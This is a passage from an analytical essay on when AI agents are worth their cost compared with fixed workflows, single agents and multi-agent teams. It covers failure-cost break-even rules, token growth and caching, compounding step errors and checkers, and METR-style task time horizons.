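| Geometric shapes | 0.30 at $0.63 | 0.35 at $2.40 | $0.35 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 at $4.75 | 0.56 at $7.03 | $0.57 |
| Medical formulas | 0.81 at $0.15 | 0.82 at $1.20 | $1.05 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 at $0.70 | 0.56 at $1.66 | none |

Averaged over the 19 tasks, the agent costs more and is less accurate than the workflow, so the workflow's advantage grows as failures become more expensive. At $10 per failure, the agent would cost about 81 cents more per case, with 80 cents of that coming from its additional mistakes. Model use is so cheap here that the choice depends almost entirely on which design succeeds more often.

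The comparison should also include the best alternative available. On the penguin questions, the plain model call beat both the agent and the workflow at $0.05 per 100 cases, so the agent's four-cent break-even against the workflow doesn't matter. On table arithmetic, the hand-written prompt scored only one point below the agent. If that prompt cost about as much as the plain call ($0.04 per 100 cases), the agent would repay its cost only when a failure costs more than 65 cents.

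These figures leave out the cost of building the system, which is usually lower for an agent because somebody has to write and tune a workflow. If a workflow for the retail task cost $5,000 more to build and saved 2.28 cents per conversation, the shop would need about 219,000 conversations to recover the money through lower model costs alone. For a task that comes up a few hundred times a year, an agent that is no more accurate than a workflow can still be cheaper.

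### Why cost per correct answer misleads

Dividing the cost of a case by the success rate is a common shortcut, but it can favor the wrong option because it leaves out the losses from failures. In the retail task, it gives 9.1 cents per correct result for the workflow and 12.6 cents for the agent. If each failure loses the shop $15, the total cost per conversation is $7.25 for the workflow and $6.67 for the agent, so the agent saves 58 cents.

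The ratio is misleading because it implicitly assigns a fixed cost to each error. The condition *c*₂/*p*₂ < *c*₁/*p*₁ is the break-even rule with *L* set to *c*₁/*p*₁, the first design's cost per correct result. Ranking the retail systems by cost per correct answer therefore treats every failure as costing 9.1 cents, whether it annoys a customer or sends $1,500 to a stranger.

That price would be right if a failure did no harm, someone noticed it at once, and another attempt was as likely to succeed as the first. Zellinger and Thomson object to the last assumption. A model with 50% accuracy needs two attempts on average only if each attempt is at a new, randomly chosen question. On the same question it may fail every time, because whatever caused the first failure is still there.

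### Putting a price on failure

*L* is the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error in two thirds of lawsuits, and one error per 100 diagnoses. The expected payout per error is then $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or about $333. This is what an error costs the doctor or the insurer in court. It leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that cares about its patients should use a much larger figure.

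In ordinary office work, even a low estimate of what an error costs is usually enough to justify paying for a more accurate system. Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, with ordinary models on hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. They were the better choice when an error cost more than $0.20, according to the paper's results section, or $0.01, according to its abstract. An error that only makes a person redo five minutes' work costs more than $0.20 at any wage above about $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses should generally use the most powerful model available. That advice applies to agents only where the agent is more accurate, and on most of the 19 tasks it wasn't.

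A single *L* also hides differences between kinds of failure. Suppose that out of 100 refund requests the workflow passes 20 to staff, at $3 each, and gets two wrong, while the agent passes on only five but gets four wrong. The agent saves $45 in staff time but makes two more mistakes. Ignoring model costs, it pays only if a mistake costs *less* than $22.50. Expensive mistakes favour the workflow because its failures are mostly requests passed to staff. A shop should therefore count requests passed to staff, wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, and assign a cost to each.

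### Why agents cost more

An agent's bill grows faster than its number of steps because the model rereads the history at every step. Let the instructions and tool descriptions take up *s* tokens, and let each step add *d* tokens of reasoning and results. The input at step *k* is *s* + (*k* − 1)*d*, so the total input over *n* steps is

*ns* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term grows roughly with the square of *n*. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens added per step, ten steps use 42,500 input tokens, 20 steps use 135,000 and 40 steps use 470,000. A workflow avoids most of this growth because its author decides what input each model call needs.

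Input therefore far exceeds output even in small tasks. Ren and Wang (2026), in *AgentPRO*, cite a ReAct agent that used about 20,000 input tokens and 230 output tokens to recommend one of four films. Larger jobs use far more tokens in total. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran coding agents built on eight models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code.

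Providers reduce this cost through prompt caching. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the earlier computation and charges less for that part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input can cost about a tenth of the normal price. In the 40-step example, only 21,500 of the 470,000 input tokens are new. If the rest cost a tenth as much, the bill falls to the equivalent of 66,350 full-price tokens, a saving of 86% (ignoring the surcharge some providers add for storing text). But the agent still rereads its history at every step, so doubling the steps from 20 to 40 still multiplies the cost by 2.8. Bai and colleagues analyzed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached input was the largest part of the bill in every phase of the work, even though each cached token costs a small fraction of what an output token does.

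Measured savings are somewhat lower. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions with and without caching for research agents given 10,000 tokens of instructions. The best caching method cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from the instructions, which never changed. A timestamp or a customer's name at the start of the prompt can eliminate this saving, because nothing after the first difference can be reused from the cache.

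Cutting the agent's history can increase its cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Delay and unpredictable bills

If somebody is waiting for the result, the right-hand side of the rule must also include the extra time multiplied by the value of that time. The agent that fetched mammography reports took 191 seconds longer per patient than the script. If a clerk paid $30 an hour waits for it, the delay adds $1.59 per patient, many times the difference in model costs. The delay costs nothing if the agent runs overnight, when nobody is waiting.

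Saving tokens doesn't necessarily save time. Ren and Wang merged some of an agent's model calls and removed redundant reading, then tested it on 115 office and app tasks that the original agent had completed at least once. Average token use fell by 41.85%, but average running time fell by only 6.61%. The modified agent completed 110 of the tasks. The five failures may be partly due to chance, since the original might also fail some of those tasks on a second attempt, but they should still be weighed against the savings.

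Costs also vary between runs of the same case. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, perhaps because they couldn't reliably detect when to stop trying.

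Agents can't reliably predict their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate it before starting a task, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. The person who sets the task has some influence over token use, though. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that reducing a full specification of a coding task to a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%.

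For the break-even rule, *c* should therefore be an average over many runs, including failed ones. An owner can cap spending to prevent runaway bills, but the cap will stop some slow runs that would have succeeded. The owner then needs to measure both *c* and *p* with the cap in place.

### Adding more agents

If one agent isn't accurate enough, a builder can add others to share the work or check it. The same rule applies, with a single agent as the cheaper design. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out the broadest test, with 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, although one model was no longer available for two of the sets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

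- In an independent team, agents work separately and the software joins their results without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate over several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a central agent but also lets the others exchange messages.

Kim and colleagues gave all the systems the same prompts and tools. They also matched the total number of iterations allowed, so a single agent could take more turns than each member of a team. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

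| Task set | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

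Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The results at the extremes depend on whether the work divides into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the central agent combined their findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, in that order. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third had anything useful to do.

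The teams also took many more turns, averaging 27.7 for a centralized team and 44.3 for a hybrid team, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues say they matched compute, but the matching probably leaves out part of what the teams used. They report equal totals of reasoning tokens, but also 3.1 times as many successes per token for the single agent as for the centralized team. Since the two had almost identical overall success rates (46.6% and 46.3%), equal token totals should have produced almost identical successes per token.

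#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents hurts performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. They base this on a regression that predicts success from features of the model, task and team. The term combining the single agent's success rate with the number of agents has a negative coefficient (−0.236, *p* = 0.004), so the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent improves.

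That *p*-value overstates the evidence for this term, because the 260 results come from only six task sets and results from the same set resemble each other. After allowing for this, Kim and colleagues describe the term as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, but they base this on a different term, the single agent's success rate by itself. That term's coefficient is positive, which shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent tend to be easier for teams too.

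The individual results fit the 45% threshold only loosely. Of 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line tasks, 15 fell on the expected side, though each success rate was based on only 20 tasks. Two other results don't fit. The decentralized team improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and the centralized team did badly on the command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below 45%. The threshold is a reasonable warning against adding agents to a system that already works, but it is too rough to use as a cutoff.

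#### How much errors multiply

By the study's measure, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. A central checker therefore seems to prevent most of this amplification.

Kim and colleagues estimate these numbers from the tokens in records of each run. They measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong final results. The rate of failed tasks rises far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates imply that independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams the ratio is 1.01. A central check does seem to help, but the failure rates give no reason to expect an unchecked team to produce 17 times as many wrong answers.

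Error amplification did not significantly predict success in the regression either. The *p*-values for its own effect (0.658) and its combination with the number of tools (0.332) were far above the usual limit of 0.05. Only its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (*p* = 0.022). The regression could hardly have isolated its effect anyway, because Kim and colleagues used one value per team structure for all tasks. With only five values, the measure is hard to separate from other differences between the structures.

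The regression explains only about 37% of the variation among configurations left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full regression is better at ranking designs, and it picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations. Those configurations came from the same six task sets, so a company with a new kind of task still has to run its own comparison.

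### What the extra tokens buy

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with one agent, all running on GPT-4.1. It ran each system three times on 3,302 problems in mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions.

| Design | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
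| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, was more accurate than the single agent overall. It used 6,324 more tokens per problem and raised accuracy by 3.05 percentage points, which is about 207,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, it is worth using if an error costs more than about 41 cents. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and answered fewer problems correctly, so they have no break-even point on this mixture of problems. Jarvis used fewer tokens but was less accurate. At the same token price, it is better than the single agent if an error costs less than about 41 cents.

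The averages combine very different results across tasks. ChatEval answered 85% of the instruction-following problems correctly, compared with 63% for the single agent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it answered only 4% correctly, compared with 49% for the single agent. Discussion can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Across 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run, a correct first answer became a wrong final answer 36 times, and a wrong first answer became a correct final answer six times.

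EvoAgent's advantage didn't carry over to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, files and tools. There it scored 36.4% against the single agent's 37.6% and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Jarvis scored highest among these designs, at 46.7%, and used fewer tokens than the single agent. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. They ran the GAIA tests only once per model, so small differences mean little, but the reversals show that rankings transfer poorly between tasks and models.

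### Teams against repeated attempts

A team makes many model calls, so it may beat a single call just by having more chances. A fair comparison gives the single model the same resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and software combined the answers, for example by majority vote. On average, the teams were 4.2 points less accurate than such baselines or others with matched resources.

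In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 pairings of models and tests. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote among their *first* answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%. The debate cost more than the vote and lost some of its gain in accuracy.

A theoretical argument also favours keeping everything in one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats the messages between agents as summaries of the full context. A summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader of the full text will do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary. Real models aren't ideal readers, and a long history can distract them. The argument also assumes that one agent could have had the whole context. In the financial tasks, the agents found different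 documents, which a single agent with the same number of turns might never have opened.

A large team of agents can be worth its cost on some tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. The agents split each proof into smaller goals and share what they establish. Giving one team more model calls worked better than starting a second, separate team, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting over became the better choice after about 22 calls.

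Teams of agents also take time that a token count doesn't measure. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a report on a competition in running industrial equipment, the multi-agent tasks used only moderate numbers of tokens but took the longest to finish because of time spent coordinating.

Most refund requests resemble the Minecraft wall more than the financial analysis, because the agent has to find the order before it can apply the policy, and apply the policy before it pays. In a disputed delivery, by contrast, one agent could question the courier while another checks the warehouse records and a third reads the customer's earlier messages. If splitting the work this way raised the success rate by ten percentage points and added 30 cents to the cost of each dispute, it would be worth doing whenever a wrong decision costs the shop more than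 $3.

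## How errors build up over many steps

The success rates compared so far are for whole cases, but an agent works through each case in many steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. An agent investigating a disputed delivery might take 50 steps. If it misreads the courier's record at step 8, it may spend the remaining 42 asking about the wrong parcel.

In the simplest model, every step has the same probability *p* of being right, the steps are independent, and any wrong step ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, a run of 10 steps succeeds 60% of the time and a run of 50 steps 7.7% of the time.

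By the same formula, the longest run an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that single-step tests understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% on such a test looks small, but it lets a model complete runs ten times as long.

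### Checking each step

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects the result of a step, such as a software test, a rule or another model. Suppose it catches a share *d* of wrong steps and wrongly rejects a share *f* of right ones, and the agent repeats a rejected step from the same starting point until the checker accepts one. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

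With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the checker accepts a right result on 90.25% of attempts and a wrong one on 0.5%. An accepted step is therefore right with probability 0.9025 / 0.9075, or about 0.9945, and a run of 50 steps succeeds about 76% of the time, compared with 7.7% without checks. Each step takes 1 / 0.9075 attempts on average, so the run needs only about 10% more attempts, plus the checks themselves.

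Without a checker, the odds that a step is right are *p* / (1 − *p*), or 19 to 1 in this example. The checker multiplies these odds by (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*), which is 9.5 here. A checker that rejects right and wrong steps at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, so it adds work without improving accuracy. The table shows how other checkers would affect the 50-step run.

| Wrong steps caught | Right steps rejected | Successful runs | Attempts per step |
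|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | No checker | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 1.08 |
| 90% | 5% | 76% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 30% | 69% | 1.49 |
| 99% | 5% | 97% | 1.11 |

Missed errors do more harm than false alarms. A checker that rejects 30% of good work mainly wastes attempts, while one that misses half of the errors lets three in four runs fail. If steps take little time or money to repeat, it is usually worth making the checker stricter, even if it then rejects more good work.

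### Checking only at the end

Suppose the shop checks only the final result, and that check is always right. One run in 13 succeeds, so a good result takes 13 full runs on average, or 650 steps. If the shop also uses the imperfect step checker, it needs 1.32 runs of about 55 step attempts each, or 73 attempts in total. Adding the step checks is cheaper as long as each one costs less than about eight times as much as the step itself.

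The difference grows quickly with the length of the run. With only a final check, a 100-step run takes about 16,900 steps per success, 26 times as many as a 50-step run. With the step checker, it takes about 190 step attempts, 2.6 times as many. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* ("botec" means back-of-the-envelope calculation) argues that if an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with the length of a task while a person's rises in proportion to it, the agent can't compete beyond a certain length, and cheaper models barely increase that length. This holds for work that nobody checks until it is finished, but checks along the way remove most of the exponential growth.

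Checks don't have to come after every step. The next table is for a 50-step run, assuming perfect checks at regular intervals. Whenever a check fails, the agent returns to the last point that passed.

| Check after every | Steps per success | Checks per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 650 | 13 |
| 25 steps | 180 | 7 |
| 10 steps | 84 | 8 |
| 5 steps | 65 | 13 |
| 1 step | 53 | 53 |

Adding one check halfway through cuts the total number of steps by more than 70%, and it also reduces the total number of checks, because the agent makes far fewer failed runs. If a check takes as much work as a step, checking after every five steps takes the least work overall of these options. If a check takes ten times as much work, perhaps because a member of staff has to read something, checking after every ten steps takes less. In the delivery dispute, a sensible place for a check is right after the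 agent decides which parcel the complaint is about, since most of the later work depends on that decision.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real errors are not independent, because some cases are harder than others. As a result, long runs succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose the agent gets every step right in the routine half of delivery disputes and 90% of steps right in the awkward half. Average accuracy is still 95%, but half of the 50-step runs now succeed instead of 7.7%. Repeating failed runs is much less useful, however, because all the failures are awkward disputes, which need 194 runs each on average to succeed.

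The evaluation organisation METR found this kind of clustering in software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A perfect final check with unlimited retries would not help with the tasks the agent always failed.

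A retry can also repeat the original mistake. In the example with the step checker, suppose half of the errors are stubborn, meaning that the model makes the same error every time it tries that step. The agent will keep retrying until the checker misses the error, so a stubborn error always gets through eventually. The success rate over 50 steps falls from 76% to about 25%. If the software instead sends the case to a person after three rejections, most of the stubborn errors become requests for help. A retry is also more likely to succeed if the model has an error message or a different tool to work with than if it gets the same prompt again.

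Other errors matter less than the formula assumes. An agent that searches for a misspelt surname and finds nothing loses a few seconds, then probably corrects the spelling and searches again. If half of all errors are harmless and the agent repairs half of the others without being told, a raw accuracy of 95% becomes an effective accuracy of 98.75%, and 53% of the 50-step runs succeed without a checker. Counting every slip in an agent's records and raising the resulting accuracy to the power *n* therefore underestimates how often the agent will succeed.

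Errors that stay in the record can lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long but simple job, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and supplied all the facts and instructions so that the models didn't need to plan. Accuracy at each step fell as the job went on, even in models that were almost perfect at a single step. The models' earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers planted more errors in the history, the models made more new ones. Larger models carried out longer jobs but still had this problem, while models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

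The task was artificial, and an office agent rarely has complete instructions. But the result implies that step checks have a benefit the formula leaves out, because a rejected error can be removed from the context before it misleads later steps. It also means that accuracy measured over ten steps may overstate accuracy at the fortieth.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) demonstrates step-by-step checking on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Even at 99.99% accuracy per move, a single unchecked attempt would have almost no chance of finishing.

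Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call, which receives the current position and the rule for choosing a move. Several calls answer the same question and the software counts their answers as votes. In the stronger version of the scheme, an answer wins when it leads by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

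*p*ᵏ / [*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ].

If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, voters who are each right 99% of the time will choose a wrong move about once in a million decisions, so a run of this length would still fail about two times in three. If each voter is right 99.9% of the time, the run would succeed 99.9% of the time. Voting therefore needs a model that is already very accurate on each step, but a small gain in that accuracy greatly improves the chance that the whole run succeeds.

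Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without a wrong move, even with a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes. The number of undecided moves shrank exponentially after the first three rounds of votes, so nearly all the model calls came in those rounds. The puzzle still took more than three million calls, though a short ordinary program can solve it.

A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that errors on those moves were correlated. This is dangerous because voting makes a shared mistake more likely to win. If only 45% of votes on a move are right and the others agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins just 35% of the time when a three-vote lead is needed to win. The researchers reduced this risk by discarding "red-flagged" responses, such as overly long or badly formatted ones, before counting the votes.

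The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each call needs only a short description of the position, not a long history. The plan is already known, and the rule leaves one correct move each time, so software can match correct answers exactly. In the refund case, several calls could vote on whether the policy allows a payment, since there are only three possible answers. They couldn't vote in the same way on the wording of a letter, because good letters would all differ. Voting also wouldn't reveal that the customer had named the wrong product, however many votes were taken.

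METR defines long tasks differently, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. MAKER shows that a very large number of steps is no barrier when somebody can isolate each one, but it gives much less reason for confidence about work that is hard to divide this way.

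### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures agents' progress on longer tasks using a metric it calls a time horizon. It pays experienced programmers and other specialists to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time humans took, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take these specialists about ten hours, though the agent may finish them much faster.

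Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. By May 2026 METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

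METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the update that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If an agent takes 300 steps on such a task and succeeds half the time, its effective accuracy per step is 99.8%. Agents that write and run code frequently meet failed tests and faulty commands, so much of that accuracy probably comes from repairing errors before they affect the result.

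The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

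#### Whether agents have a half-life

A horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but a shop also needs to know how quickly the success rate changes for shorter and longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by the length of one horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 20-hour tasks and about 6% of 40-hour tasks.

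Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

2 to the power −(*t*/*T*)ᵏ.

Here *k* is a number fitted to the data, unrelated to the votes in MAKER. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when it is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a ten-hour horizon.

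| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

On this account, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones. The last row also implies that skilled people are reliable for less than half a second. Nobody believes that, so the curve deserves little trust far from the data. The log-logistic curve that METR uses gives 99% horizons 20 times as long, and Hamilton found that it fits slightly better. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

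The analysis compares the results of tasks of different lengths and doesn't observe when a run goes wrong, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if each task has a constant one, because the hard tasks fail early and leave the easy ones. The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both multiply the length by ten.

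### Success on real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers ordinary work, and estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

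If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving about 5% in March and 21% in October for the longer tasks. The actual figures are much higher, which fits the falling failure rate that Hamilton found. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hold back long tasks that they expect an agent to fail. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, better choices about what to delegate could also explain part of the rise since March.

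The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The tasks may also have differed in length. Even so, a company can learn little about how an agent will do on a particular job from its average success rate or time horizon alone.

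Human help during a run raises these rates considerably. In an earlier OpenAI report, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. The people who stepped in served as the step checker, catching a run that had gone wrong before the agent wasted the rest of it.

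Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's horizons. By his estimates, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long on a METR-style measure as in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as in real work at Google. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because Naam derives the METR-style figures from a separate index of AI capability and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR itself gives reasons to expect a large gap. Its human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than regular staff, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it.

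METR's November update included some work that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check whether each attempt worked, and the same programs can check an agent's work during a run. An agent choosing a research direction has neither advantage, so it is likely to make more errors at each step and have fewer of them caught.

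## Whether a step can be checked automatically

Mistakes are much easier to catch in some steps of a refund run than in others. A few lines of code can look up what the customer paid for the lamp and reject a refund of any other amount. No program can check the tone of the letter to her in the same way. The third premise, that errors come to light during the run, depends on what share of the important steps can be checked automatically, as the refund amount can.

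For the purpose of choosing a design, a step is checkable if it meets four conditions:

1. A check exists.
2. The check costs less than redoing the work.
3. The check rarely accepts the errors that this system makes.
4. The check tests what the owner wants, and not a stand-in for it.

In a long agent run, a check can be worthwhile even if it costs several times as much as a cheap model's step. For the condition on cost, the check should therefore be compared with redoing the work to a standard the owner would trust. If a clerk needs as long to confirm the agent's choice of order as to find the order herself, the agent has saved her no time.

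A checker makes a false accept when it passes a wrong result. How often this happens depends on who or what made the errors. A rule that rejects badly formatted legal citations will catch many of a careless trainee's mistakes but few of a language model's, because the citations a model invents are usually formatted correctly. A team should therefore test a checker on past mistakes made by the agent it will check. If the checker rejects all of 30 such mistakes chosen at random, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of the agent's mistakes.

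A stand-in is a result that is easier to test than the one the owner wants and usually occurs with it. The payment system's confirmation is a stand-in for a correct refund because it shows only that the money left the account.

Some tasks allow a check on the final result but not on each step. A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, but a digit entered halfway through may be wrong even if it doesn't repeat another in its row, column or box. In other tasks, every step can pass its check and the result can still be wrong. A program can match every line of an expense claim to a receipt and still accept the wrong total, because the employee left a receipt out of the claim.

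### Easy to check and easy to do

How hard a task is to do is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which Jason Wei (2025) calls "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as rewriting it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

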